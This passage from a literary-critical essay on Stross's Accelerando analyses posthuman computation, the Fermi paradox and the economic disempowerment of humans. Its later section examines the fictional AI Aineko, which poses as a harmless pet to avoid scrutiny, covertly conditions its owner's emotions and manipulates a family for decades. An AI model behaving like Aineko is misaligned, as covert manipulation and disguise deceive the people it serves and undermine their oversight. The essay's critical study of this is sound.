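In chapter 5 the figure then jumps to 10⁴² MIPS, with only a thousandth of the planetary mass converted. The narrator says this is enough for a billion civilizations like the one that existed before the planets were dismantled, which is right if that civilization had 10³³ MIPS. In chapter 8, though, the finished brain will be equivalent to a planet of six billion people around every star in the Milky Way. With 100 to 400 billion stars in the galaxy, that comes to less than 3 × 10³⁹ MIPS, several hundred times less than the unfinished brain already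 had in chapter 5.

### The limit set by heat

The larger figure also conflicts with a physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit. Erasing sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. To compensate, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature T, the computer must therefore give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature.

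Dividing the Sun's output by this gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives a similar maximum, about 10⁴⁷, for a shell at 290 K. But the brain in chapter 5 runs at 10⁴² MIPS, or 10⁴⁸ instructions a second. Even if each instruction erased only one bit, it would need nearly eight times the Sun's power, and ordinary processors erase far more than one bit per instruction. The brain is also too hot, because in chapter 6 its processors orbit no farther out than Mercury did and their backs glow dull red, which means at least 800 K.

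A colder brain could manage 10⁴⁸ one-bit erasures a second. Wright's formula, which gives a slightly higher rate than the simple division, puts the necessary temperature at about 50 K. A shell that cold would be almost twice as far from the Sun as Neptune, but the novel's brain is still being built around the inner planets.

Reversible computing is the other way around the limit. Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing anything. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) mentions this exception. Wright adds that a reversible machine would still make errors, and that correcting them produces the usual entropy. Reversible circuits also tend to save energy by running slowly, which is a drawback for minds whose great advantage is speed.

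These results make it hard to reconcile the novel's nested shells with its figure of 10⁴² MIPS. Computers efficient enough to reach that figure would gain no total computation from nesting, though the hot inner shells might still be useful for quick replies. The comparison with the Milky Way in chapter 8 doesn't have this problem, because at 300 K there is enough sunlight for that many minds even if every instruction erases some fifty bits.

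### Why the minds stay near their star

The faster a mind thinks, the longer signal delays seem to it. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, the roughly 33 minutes light takes to cross the full width of Earth's orbit and return would feel like 63 years. A reply from ten light-years away would take 20 million subjective years, a ridiculous delay for a single political community according to the essay *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Bradbury (1999) agreed in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* that making the brain larger brings diminishing returns, since light takes longer to cross it.

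The minds in the novel are faster still. The narrator says they will have lived through many billions of years by the time Amber's starship comes home. If that means ten billion years during a voyage of about thirty, they run at about 300 million times human speed.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, also keeps them at home. The brain can exchange far less information with the outside than its processors exchange with each other. Amber's tiny ship has room for its human crew, but the minds of the inner system are at least a trillion times as complex as humanity, so one could travel only by leaving nearly all of itself behind.

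A commenter on the LessWrong post, writing from memory, explains the idea in economic terms. The posthuman economy changes so quickly that leaving even briefly would be close to suicide. Sending a probe to another star wouldn't be worthwhile either, because the economy would have changed a billion times over by the time the probe arrived. The same reasoning would apply to aliens, which gives the novel an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has visited us if intelligent life is common. In chapter 9, space is littered with burnt-out Matrioshka brains whose makers stayed close to their own suns.

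If advanced civilizations usually build Matrioshka brains and stay inside them, that may explain why there are no visitors. But their waste heat should then be visible to astronomers as many infrared stars of the kind Dyson described. Wright's 2020 review reports that a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars found no good candidates, and neither did searches for whole galaxies full of such structures. Dust around ordinary stars can look similar, so these searches cannot rule out rare cases, but the novel's explanation requires Matrioshka brains to be common.

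Astronomers in *Accelerando* have detected computronium in the Andromeda galaxy. Manfred tells Pamela that it already made up about seventy percent of the galaxy's ordinary matter 2.9 million years ago. This is hard to reconcile with the bandwidth explanation, because either a civilization spread across that galaxy or almost every star in it produced its own.

### One probe and a chain of contracts

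The LessWrong post questions whether expansion would stop at all. Even if nearly every posthuman stays at home, a single one that sends out self-copying probes can eventually threaten all the matter within reach, including the dim stars where humans have taken refuge. In the comments, the poster asks why there are no pioneers like the Pilgrims, who would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, argues more generally that somebody will leave unless one agent is powerful enough to stop everyone else.

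The energy required would hardly deter anyone. Amber's ship weighs one kilogram, its sail weighs a hundred, and it covers three light-years in just under seven years. At a little under half the speed of light, it has a kinetic energy of about 10¹⁸ joules, which the Sun emits in three billionths of a second. Even if the launching lasers wasted 99 percent of their energy, they would use less than a millionth of a second of the Sun's output. The sender wouldn't have to go along either, since a probe only needs enough intelligence to build a factory, and the lobsters were running one on a comet decades earlier.

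A posthuman that cares only about the next few moments might still not bother with a distant star system. The commenter who recalled the bandwidth explanation thinks that a chain of contracts could get round this. An agent that never looks more than a second ahead can still buy a contract that it expects to sell within the second. The buyer expects to resell it just as quickly, and so on, until the last contract in the chain gives its owner the star system. The price today therefore reflects the value of the star system, even though none of the agents would have waited for it. Human investors do something similar when they buy a thirty-year bond and sell it the next morning.

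The chain of resales gets around each investor's short horizon, but anyone who can earn a return at home will still pay less for a prize the longer it takes to arrive. If the posthuman economy grows by one percent in each subjective year, a claim that matures in 5,000 such years is worth practically nothing today. At 300 million times human speed, those 5,000 years pass in about nine minutes, which is too little time to reach another star.

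The economy inside the shells cannot keep growing at one percent a year, because it has one star's light and a fixed amount of matter. Once its owners are using all of that as efficiently as physics allows, there is little left at home to invest in and returns fall towards zero. A second star then begins to look valuable even if it is millions of subjective years away, though somebody must still want to use it, perhaps a copy of the sender that is willing to live there. The bandwidth explanation therefore works best while a Matrioshka brain is under construction, but to account for the missing aliens it must also hold for civilizations that finished theirs long ago.

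## The Vile Offspring and how humans are out-competed

Pamela Macx coins the name "Vile Offspring" at a party on Saturn. Her grandson Sirhan has just explained why uploaded humans can no longer earn a living in the inner solar system, and Pamela, who lived through the change, tells him it wasn't so bloodless at the time. She compares it to ethnic cleansing, in which one group herds people it thinks worthless into a ghetto and then decides they aren't worth feeding. The extropians had called posthumans "mind children", the title of Moravec's book, but Pamela thinks her name suits them better. By the next chapter, the other refugees use the insult as an ordinary name.

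### What the Vile Offspring are

A guide for new arrivals on Saturn calls the Vile Offspring "weakly godlike intelligences". It explains that they aren't supernatural, and that they come from an advanced society that learned to create minds and to turn human minds into software. Their ancestry is mixed, since hundreds of millions of humans have given up their bodies by chapter 6 and some of the new minds are AIs that organized themselves. Stross also blames an attack by self-aware corporations for pushing humanity aside. Sirhan expects to deal with later generations that "barely remember us".

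The Vile Offspring take planets apart for computronium and leave the Earth's plants in the dark. The refugees hear rumours that they are sending a ship to fetch something from the alien router, and that they are altering space-time to get around the physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold. The narrator finds the latest generation less openly hostile than the posthumans of earlier decades, though "much more alien".

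Stross leaves open whether the Vile Offspring are conscious. Sirhan says that taking on all the extensions needed for Economics 2.0 replaces a human's continuous thread of consciousness with a log of bids and requests between software agents. He says the result is very efficient but no longer a conscious human being. Amber found "postconscious" processes in the alien Matrioshka brain. But Sirhan is talking about converted humans and Amber about a ruin, and neither has examined a mind that originated in the inner system. In chapter 6 the narrator even calls Matrioshka brains "the pinnacles of sentient civilization".

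### Resimulated people

Most readers of the guide are the resimulated people whom the Vile Offspring send to Saturn. The guide can only infer how the Vile Offspring make them, but the method seems to go like this:

1. Collect everything the dead person wrote, and work out a genome from their relatives' descendants.
2. Search for a state of a human brain that would have produced those writings.
3. Run the resulting mind and experience its life.
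4. Transmit the mind and the genome to Saturn, where charities provide a body.

The search has very little data to work from. A prolific author might leave ten million words, or about 10⁸ bits at a generous ten bits a word. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so even at one bit per synapse the writings would supply only a millionth of the information the search needs. A complete genome would add about a ten-thousandth. The rest has to come from what all human brains have in common, and from guesswork. Many different minds would fit the same records, much as many different models of the lobster's stomach circuit produced the same rhythm.

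This supports the guide's strict view of identity. The guide tells newcomers that they are alive for the first time and that their memory of dying is fabricated. They may take the original's name if that person is dead, but they can't claim the original's property or family. Their memories have suspicious gaps, and their skills are almost certainly obsolete.

Nobody on Saturn knows why the Vile Offspring do this. The guide suggests historical research, role-playing, revenge and "economic forgery". The narrator says the Vile Offspring are exploring every possible human experience from the inside, and that a gram of their computronium can run through all the possible lives of one person in a few minutes. The solar system has either six billion people or sixty billion, depending on whether copies of posthumans and simulations of the dead count. Many possible lives are horrible, so if the simulations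 can feel, what happens to them before their release may be worse than anything the Vile Offspring do to the refugees. In 2013, Stross wrote in blog notes on the novel that most of humanity dies and then comes back "in mutilated form".

### How far to run

Amber thinks Saturn has at most a billion seconds, about 32 years, before the Vile Offspring come for it. She wants a state of emergency and an immediate effort to build a starship. Sirhan would instead store billions of people on a distant comet and run them at a fraction of normal speed until they found a new world.

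Manfred doubts distance alone will save anyone. At a party for Amber's campaign, he tells a guest, Sameena, that nobody can outrun a collapse of the false vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter. He believes distant civilizations are already experimenting with this, and he wants to go and talk to them. Sameena replies that superhuman minds have existed for billions of years without destroying the universe, so that outcome is unlikely. She also thinks the evidence for these civilizations is weak.

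Her second point is stronger than her first, because nobody would be left to notice a collapse that had reached them. The disagreement matters to the voters because how far they need to go depends on what they are running from. A dim star with little matter or sunlight may be far enough away if those are all the Vile Offspring want, but no star is far enough if they can damage space itself.

### The argument premise by premise

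The threat to the refugees doesn't depend on hatred. Characters explain parts of it in several scenes, and together these make an argument:

1. The matter and energy around a star are limited.
2. Minds that shed human traits get more out of each gram and each watt than humans do.
3. Nobody can make every such mind hold back.
4. Humans have nothing to offer that the winners couldn't get more cheaply in some other way.
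5. Humans therefore lose the matter and energy that keep them alive, even if nobody sets out to harm them.

Sirhan gives the best evidence for the second premise. The first uploads could copy themselves to fill any computer they could afford, and could run faster than real time. But they were still human, and their labour became "a permanently deflating commodity". Copying helps to explain why, because if an employer can duplicate a worker for the price of the hardware, competition pushes pay for that work down to the cost of running one more copy. Retraining doesn't help ("You can't retrain as a seagull," says Sirhan), because the new jobs need a different kind of mind.

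The third premise would fail if there were a singleton, a single agent with enough power to settle all major questions and prevent rivals. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* describes the novel as about as optimistic as a story can plausibly be when many powers compete and nobody builds a friendly AI that can set permanent safeguards. Few readers would call the fate of Stross's humans hopeful, so this is a bleak judgement on worlds without a singleton.

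The fourth premise is not quite true in the novel, since the Vile Offspring evidently have some use for human lives and histories. Sirhan hopes to sell them an archive of human experience. But having something the Offspring want doesn't protect humans if the Offspring can take it. In his 2013 notes, Stross wrote that competition leaves humans as "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource – like the dodo". In the novel, Sirhan serves egg mayonnaise at his party and jokes that it largely explains why dodos died out the first time. Sailors did eat dodos, but rats, pigs and other animals that came with the ships probably did more damage by eating the eggs.

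Stross's humans suffer violence as well as competition, although the argument that they are out-competed depends only on the competition. Pamela remembers forced conversions and people who starved among plenty, and the narrator of chapter 6 expects that there will "probably be a war".

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec had already described companies out-competing humans. He compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He predicted that automated industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". He thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robot companies and using the money to support people. Stross undermines that remedy in the first chapter of *Accelerando*, where companies already move too fast for the tax authorities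 to keep up.

### What comparative advantage can and cannot do

Economists' standard answer to the fourth premise goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does the work in which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can grow 100 meals or produce 1,000 designs, while a human can grow 2 meals or produce 1 design. The machine gives up 10 designs for each meal it grows, while the human gives up only half a design. If they trade at 5 designs a meal, the human can exchange an hour's crop for 10 designs, ten times what she would have made herself. The machine spends 36 seconds making those designs instead of 72 seconds growing the meals. Both sides gain, even though the machine farms 50 times faster.

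This example treats land as free. Suppose instead that the human needs one field to grow her 20 meals a day, and that a machine could cover the same field with solar panels and use the power to make more designs. She works ten hours a day and must eat 3 of the meals. Suppose too that machines are plentiful, so competition sets the price of a meal at what it costs a machine to grow one, which is 10 designs' worth of work plus a twentieth of the day's rent on the field. Nobody will pay the human more than 200 designs for her day's farming, because a machine could do the same work in 12 minutes, in which it could otherwise make 200 designs.

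| What the field earns a machine, in designs a day | Price of a meal, in designs | Meals that a day's wage buys | Meals that a day's rent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 510 | 0.4 | 19.6 |

The wage is 200 designs in every row. It no longer buys three meals a day once a machine can earn more than about 1,130 designs from the field. In the last row, the worker starves even though trade still benefits both sides. Two-fifths of a meal is better than nothing, and an employer who pays slightly less than 200 designs makes a profit. Someone who owns the field can rent it out and eat almost as well as when she farmed it for free.

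Something like this happened to horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He points out that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Horses also owned no land that could have fed them without a wage.

The economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar limit on wages in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. The 200 designs in the example are a wage of this kind.

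By chapter 4, Stross has human brains supplying a hundred-thousandth of the solar system's computing power. If all computing power earned the same return, human work would earn the same share of total income. Workers in the United States now receive about 60 percent of total income, so the economy would have to grow 60,000-fold to keep total wages where they are. Even then, the same wages would buy less of anything whose supply is fixed, such as land.

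Restrepo's humans are better off than Stross's in one respect, because they remain in the same market as the machines and some may keep jobs that don't need to be automated for the economy to grow. Humans in the novel cannot take part in the main economy at all.

### Whether property would protect the owners

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans might be able to keep the property their survival would depend on. His 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell and needn't share the neighbours' values, but does need them to respect property. Hanson's main safeguard is for the robots to keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Robbing humans would then weaken the rules that protect the robots from each other. Humans could live comfortably on their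 investments, even with a tiny share of a very rich economy.

The novel contains some support for this. When Amber's starship comes home bankrupt, a long-forgotten trust fund that has survived the end of capitalism pays for new bodies for everyone aboard. She assumes her father set it up.

The Amber who stayed at home shows how an owner can lose everything without being robbed. Her state near Jupiter had powerful lasers and drew enormous energy from the motion of a small moon. After Economics 2.0 took over, it had to trade its energy for outside thinking, and within a few years it was poor. Retirees can hire someone to manage their money, but they need some way to tell whether the manager is cheating them. Sirhan says an unaugmented human can't even know how to invest in the new economy. The guide advises against signing contracts with anyone who uses Economics 2.0.

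Hanson's safeguard also fails in the novel. Sirhan explains that few people in the outer system bother to break the law, because it is easier to buy a ready-made legal system and adapt it to their aims. The bailiffs who come for Amber's cat are companies that may be using the legal code of her former state, and they threaten to blow up the city if it refuses. A shared law protects humans only if the stronger party cannot replace it or write humans out of it. European settlers in North America and Australia had strong property rights among themselves while they took land from the people already living there.

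*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why such protection might weaken even without a hostile AI. Markets and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, prosperous or represented. Companies that grow rich by using AI can lobby against rules that would slow them down, which makes them richer still. Governments have seized property and revoked rights before. Regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people, but that limit would disappear if states no longer did.

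"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, and the novel has an example of each. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. On Saturn, food, housing and even monster trucks are free, and the guide describes a society richer than any its readers have heard of, which is still "a poverty-stricken backwater compared to its neighbors". In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop supplying what humans need. The Earth's starving plants are an example, although the Vile Offspring seem to take the sunlight without bidding for it.

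Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. While some tasks still need people, better machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, too many people compete for them. Stross's uploads go through something similar. Many move into computers expecting a boom, then find that nobody needs their labour.

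The main difference is that Stross's scenario requires uploads, sentient companies and a new economic system, while *Gradual Disempowerment* requires only AI that keeps getting better at ordinary jobs and institutions that keep following their present incentives. Another paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, and traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and by making sure that people's needs are met, which Moravec's tax would do.

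### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as rich companies lobbying for weaker rules, but not feedback that would slow it down, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. People also act on what they expect, so the belief that powerful AI is coming could cause conflict and political upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

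Some people in *Accelerando* do resist. Greenpeace sends squatters to occupy two asteroids, leaders denounce uploads as soulless machines, and billions of people refuse to take part. Pamela joins a movement against altering the human genome and lets herself grow old. Saturn bans the formation of limited liability companies. But Stross treats much of this as comedy, as when he mentions record sales of tinfoil-lined hats, and none of it changes the outcome. Jedlička could fairly make the same complaint about the novel.

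The third premise offers a reply. Kulveit and colleagues, like Vinge, expect those who resist the pressure to adopt AI to lose out to those who don't, and Saturn's ban has no force in the inner system. Resistance therefore has to include nearly everyone who could build the competing machines, and it has to come early, while the economy still needs human workers and strikes can still do damage. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight over AI, but humans could lose it. The paper itself allows for sudden breaks as well as reversals.

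### Whether the successors would be worthy heirs

Some people would accept the outcome. Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds because he thought humans could be proud to give way to them, as parents do to their children. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should plan for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. On this view, the Vile Offspring may lead richer lives than humans did, and preferring human bodies is a prejudice.

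Pamela comes closer to this view than her insult suggests. She believes that the old have a duty to make way for the new, and she sacrifices her life to save her family. But unlike the people of Earth, she chooses to go. Even if the successors' lives are wonderful, that doesn't entitle them to starve the people who are already there. One generation can succeed another without forcing it out, as when parents leave everything to their children.

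The case for seeing posthuman successors as heirs also depends on whether they are conscious. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value. In one, uploads hand over more of their thinking to specialized modules that do it better, until efficient combinations of modules run everything and nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up play, humour and anything else that doesn't help them compete. Sirhan's log of bids and requests, in a story that *Asimov's* published in December 2003, closely resembles the first case.

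Bostrom described these outcomes as possibilities. He thought that if competition did favour these minds, only global coordination, perhaps through a singleton, could prevent such outcomes. Stross's refugees have no such power to appeal to, so they argue about starships. Bostrom's scenarios also don't require taking anything from humans by force, since people could bring them about by accepting one useful improvement after another.

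The Vile Offspring could be out-competed too. Amber suspects that a later economic system consumed the builders of the alien Matrioshka brain. Her ship brings home the Slug, a sentient financial swindle from the alien network, and its arrival drives Economics 2.0 into a "furious survivalist arms race". About ten years later, Economics 2.0 is becoming obsolete. Anyone who accepts the Vile Offspring as heirs must therefore also accept whatever replaces them.

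## Aineko, the robot cat that steers a family

Aineko, a superhuman mind in *Accelerando*, stays interested in the humans and does not starve them. It begins as Manfred Macx's robot cat and keeps coming back to his family for more than two centuries. In the last chapter it tells them that it has been raising them as a hobby.

### From Sony toy to ruler of a city

In "Lobsters", Aineko is a late-model Sony that Manfred improves in his spare minutes with an open-source development kit. It mews when he comes in and hides under the dresser when he is upset. Someone keeps sending him dead kittens with their brains scooped out, so he half suspects that the cat contains stolen brain maps. Pamela is revealed as the sender on the chapter's last page, when she leaves another box outside Manfred's door.

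Pamela works on the cat too. In *Survivor*, Stross (2005) explains that she wanted to reach Manfred through something he loved, so she hacked the cat whenever he moved its neural network into a better body. By "Troubadour", set three years after "Lobsters", her interest in feline neuroanatomy has helped make Aineko "more cat than robot". Manfred keeps the cat after the divorce, but it still returns Pamela's calls.

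"Troubadour" also contains the first hint that Aineko might be more than a pet. Part of Manfred's thinking happens in his metacortex, a cloud of software agents that borrows processing time from nearby machines, including the cat. While he sleeps, the metacortex uses electrodes in his brain to fill his dreams of Pamela with shame and revulsion, which should make the divorce easier. Stross writes that Aineko, purring on his pillow, knows he is suffering but doesn't care as long as its power supply is clean and there are no intruders. Later, Manfred senses "a subtle intrusion" in the marriage that neither he nor Pamela caused. He tells himself it is too early for anyone to be hacking minds like his.

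Aineko's abilities grow quickly after that. It decodes the alien signal, travels to the router with Amber, and in "Nightfall" schemes to free the travellers from the virtual worlds where aliens have trapped them. By "Elector" it governs the humans' city on Saturn, where it has replaced some less capable expert systems. The guide for new arrivals describes it as a "weakly godlike intelligence", like the Vile Offspring, but one that chooses to live among humans. It later negotiates the first refugee settlements around a brown dwarf, a dim object too small to shine as a star, and disappears into the router network.

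### What Aineko asks for

When Aineko returns in "Survivor", it first meets Manni, a seven-year-old clone of Manfred whom Sirhan and his wife Rita are raising. It wants Manni to take it to his father. It offers him a story, threatens to rip his face off, and then winds round his ankles, purring. Manni shouts for his mother, who recognizes the cat and recoils.

Aineko has received a message that claims to come from another copy of Manfred, one who went exploring with another copy of Aineko. The message promises a short cut to the great minds at the edge of the observable universe and says the travellers have learned who built the wormhole network. But it could be a trap, like the lobster disguises of the Wunch. Aineko proposes a test:

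1. Copy an adult Manfred who has all his memories and has never been part of Aineko.
2. Shut the copy in an isolated computer with the message, for a lifetime or two if necessary.
3. Let out a single bit, a yes or no to whether Aineko can trust the message.
4. Destroy the computer's contents, including the copy.

Aineko already has its own model of Manfred, but that model knows too much about Aineko, and a hostile message could extract that knowledge. A longer answer might carry an attack. If Aineko promised to rescue the copy after a "yes", the copy would have a reason to lie.

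The precautions are sensible but incomplete. A hostile message can succeed without smuggling anything out, because its sender needs only a "yes" from Manfred, and the message has a lifetime alone with him in which to get one. Aineko claims to understand human minds completely. If the sender does too, Manfred is a poor choice of judge. A copy that will die either way also gains no more by helping Aineko than by lying.

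In return, Aineko offers Manfred a living Pamela, recreated from its memory of her, and promises to leave the family alone. Manfred objects that a version of him will die. Aineko replies that he is a copy himself and will never know what the other version went through.

Aineko then takes credit for "hybridizing" Pamela with Manfred and admits it used crude emotional conditioning to part them, because "a contented Manfred is an idle Manfred". By the time he burned out, Amber was ready to take over. Aineko says it wasn't doing this before it became self-aware, but that raising Macxes later became a good hobby. It is giving up the hobby because they stubbornly refuse to become more than human.

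Pamela urges Manfred to refuse, but he says yes. Aineko laughs and says he has just given it permission to "copy and enslave" him. Manni, who has been listening in the doorway and has a bony scythe for a third arm, kills the cat's body. Manfred thinks Aineko planned this too, and that it wanted to leave the family for good, so it gave them reasons to hate it and provoked Manni into providing a satisfying ending. He assumes it has copied him anyway and the copy is probably dead.

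If Manfred is right, the confession is weak evidence, since Aineko would have wanted to sound as hateful as possible. The part about the divorce fits the earlier scenes in which Manfred's own software turns him against Pamela. Aineko's explanation, that it parted them to get more work out of Manfred, fits less well. In "Troubadour" Manfred runs out of ideas after he settles in with the gentler Annette, and he wonders whether he needs Pamela's domination to be creative. If he does, parting them probably made him less productive.

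Aineko's handling of the family that day is easier to check. It cannot steal a copy of Manfred from the temple that stores the dead, but its arrival alarms Rita, who calls Sirhan away from a conversation with Manfred's ghost there. Sirhan mentions the cat as he leaves, and the ghost is curious enough to choose a new body. Meanwhile, the recreated Pamela visits an adult software version of Manni, calls Aineko the family curse, and gets him to take on Manfred's memories. He merges with the new Manfred, and they go to question the cat. Despite her warning, Pamela has helped bring Aineko the adult it needed, one with a sense of continuity.

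### Why a pet may do better than a threat

In a 2025 comment on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, Stross explained that Aineko has worked out that it can manipulate humans more easily if it looks like a toy or a pet than if it looks like a Dalek, one of the armoured aliens in *Doctor Who*.

Looking like a pet helps Aineko because people hide their plans from a threat and look for a way to switch it off, but they take a pet home. Manfred talks in front of Aineko, carries it across Europe on his shoulder and upgrades it himself, which gives it the information and computing power it needs to manage him. The advantage also grows over time. Pamela says a posthuman can simulate people especially well if they gave it years of access to the devices that store their memories, before they realized what it was becoming.

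But posing as a pet limits what Aineko can ask for without giving itself away, so it has to arrange for people to want what it wants, which can take decades. The disguise also eventually stops working. Sirhan and Rita know what Aineko is, so it has to bargain with them, and it tells Sirhan that it provoked his anger early so that he wouldn't explode at a more delicate moment.

The lobsters got what they wanted much faster by being honest. Manfred hung up on them when they posed as the KGB, but found them a job on the day they told him what they were. Their request was easy for him to grant and also solved Franklin's problem. A disguise is more useful to a mind whose honest request people would refuse. Manfred presumably would have refused if his cat had asked him to leave Pamela so that he would get more done.

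### Persuasion, manipulation and care

Persuading someone means offering reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulating them means getting around their judgement, for instance by changing their feelings without their knowledge or by arranging events so that only one choice seems natural. Both are methods, whereas care is a motive, the wish that someone's life should go well for their own sake, so a person who cares can still manipulate, as parents sometimes do.

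| What Aineko does | Method | Evidence of care |
|---|---|---|
| Guards Manfred while he sleeps | Neither | Little, since it is indifferent to his distress |
| Turns Manfred against Pamela | Manipulation | None, since it wants more work from him |
| Steers Amber from Sirhan's father towards another man, as Sirhan believes | Manipulation | Unknown |
| Frees the travellers in "Nightfall" | Neither, as far as the travellers are concerned | Some, though it needs to escape too |
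| Runs the city on Saturn | Probably both | The best case, though owners also look after livestock |
| Explains the test to Manfred | Persuasion, with a threat to stay until it gets its way | None for the copy |
| Provokes Manni into killing the cat, as Manfred believes | Manipulation | Possible, if it wants the family to feel free |

Stross never shows Manfred asking for the conditioning in "Troubadour", and if Aineko was directing it, as it later says, Manfred had no chance to refuse. The conditioning would be harder to judge if he had ordered it, because people sometimes ask a therapist to weaken an attachment that makes them miserable, and the metacortex is part of his own mind.

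Aineko reunites Pamela with Manfred without asking what she wants, though the reunion looks kind. It offers her as a payment, in front of her, and when she objects to being talked about like a slave, it asks what makes her think she isn't one. She may still be happy with Manfred, and Aineko tells the couple they will be happy together this time, "without me pushing you apart".

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared real AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive even when the human experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. The researchers attribute this mainly to how much information the AI could supply and how quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited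 to human writing speed and length.

These results provide little evidence about Aineko's usual methods, because it seldom argues with anyone until the last chapter. Instead, it changes feelings through electrodes, influences who ends up with whom, and can wait for a generation to grow up.

### Whether Aineko tells the story

In the same 2025 comment, Stross wrote that Aineko narrates the novel and is not benevolent, and that the human "survivors" of the final chapter are simulations it is running "for its own reasons". In May 2026 he wrote on the discussion site Hacker News, where he posts as cstross, that "our entire species is extinct" by the end of the novel. In his 2013 blog notes on the novel, he had already called Aineko "our narrative perspective" and described the cat's body as a sock puppet.

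Readers could easily miss this. The LessWrong poster replied that he had missed or forgotten it. Kirkus Reviews simply counted Aineko as one of the family. *Book Note* (2005), on the reader's blog DD-B, remarked that the novel never explains the cat.

Several passages suggest that Aineko is the narrator. At the start of "Survivor", the narrator remarks on how long it has been between "visits to the Macx dynasty", and the visitor in that chapter is Aineko. A few lines later the narrator says "I wonder who we'll find here?", although most of the book is in the third person. The news bulletins address the reader as "human" and later as "little tapeworm", in much the same tone Aineko uses with Sirhan. Aineko also promises Manni a story, and later in the chapter the narrator begins a passage with "Once upon a time there was a pet cat", then asks whether anyone in the family ever wondered what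 Aineko wanted. If Aineko can simulate people exactly, that would also explain how the narrator knows their private thoughts.

An ordinary sarcastic narrator would also explain all of this. The insults are weak evidence, because Manfred talks about "canned primates" in the first chapter. The narrator also asks "who knows?" about Pamela's love life after the divorce, which is an odd question for a mind that claims to know her completely, unless it is being coy. Still, nothing in these passages rules out Aineko as the narrator, and the opening of "Survivor" makes more sense if Aineko is speaking.

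Some passages also support the claim that the survivors are simulations. The narrator describes Manfred's surroundings as "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof". Aineko assures the family that their memories are accurate, but only as a record of what they experienced, which may differ from what happened. After the cat dies, Manfred says only that this version of him "thinks he's here".

This reading makes Aineko's errand hard to understand. Aineko says it needs a Manfred who has never been part of it, which rules out a Manfred inside its own simulation. It would also have no reason to worry about the temple's security or to borrow the family's fabricator. The visit could be a rehearsal, since Sirhan says that Aineko scripts its dealings with people in advance, but a rehearsal suggests that there are real people to rehearse for, and Stross says there are none. Aineko might have some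 other purpose, but nothing in the chapter indicates what it is.

Stross's account answers the LessWrong poster's complaint that humans could not have survived so close to such powerful minds. But the account requires the narrator to be lying, or describing a simulated world, when it reports that humanity has spread across a hundred light-years. Readers who distrust the narrator that much also have less reason to believe the hints that the world is a simulation.

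Stross's later comments are good evidence of what he meant, but he can forget things or change his mind. His Hacker News comment dates the magazine publication of "Lobsters" to 2002, while the book gives June 2001. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason to check his other recollections against the novel. The novel supports his claim about the narrator fairly well. His claim about the simulations is possible, but a reader who takes the last chapter at face value isn't misreading it.

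Even if Stross is right about the simulations, "extinct" may be misleading. Manfred argued in the first chapter that uploaded minds should count as people. By that standard, he and Pamela are still people when they walk off together "without adult supervision" at the end, although Aineko is still running them.

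## The Eschaton, an AI that forbids time travel

The Eschaton of *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise* has power over all of humanity, announces what it wants in a few sentences, and then mostly leaves people alone, whereas Aineko in *Accelerando* steers one family and hides this for decades. Stross said in Lebkowsky's discussion on the WELL that the two stories are not connected, so *Books by Stross, Charles*, Fourmilab's page of reviews, is mistaken in placing the Eschaton's origin in *Accelerando*.

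### The scattering of humanity

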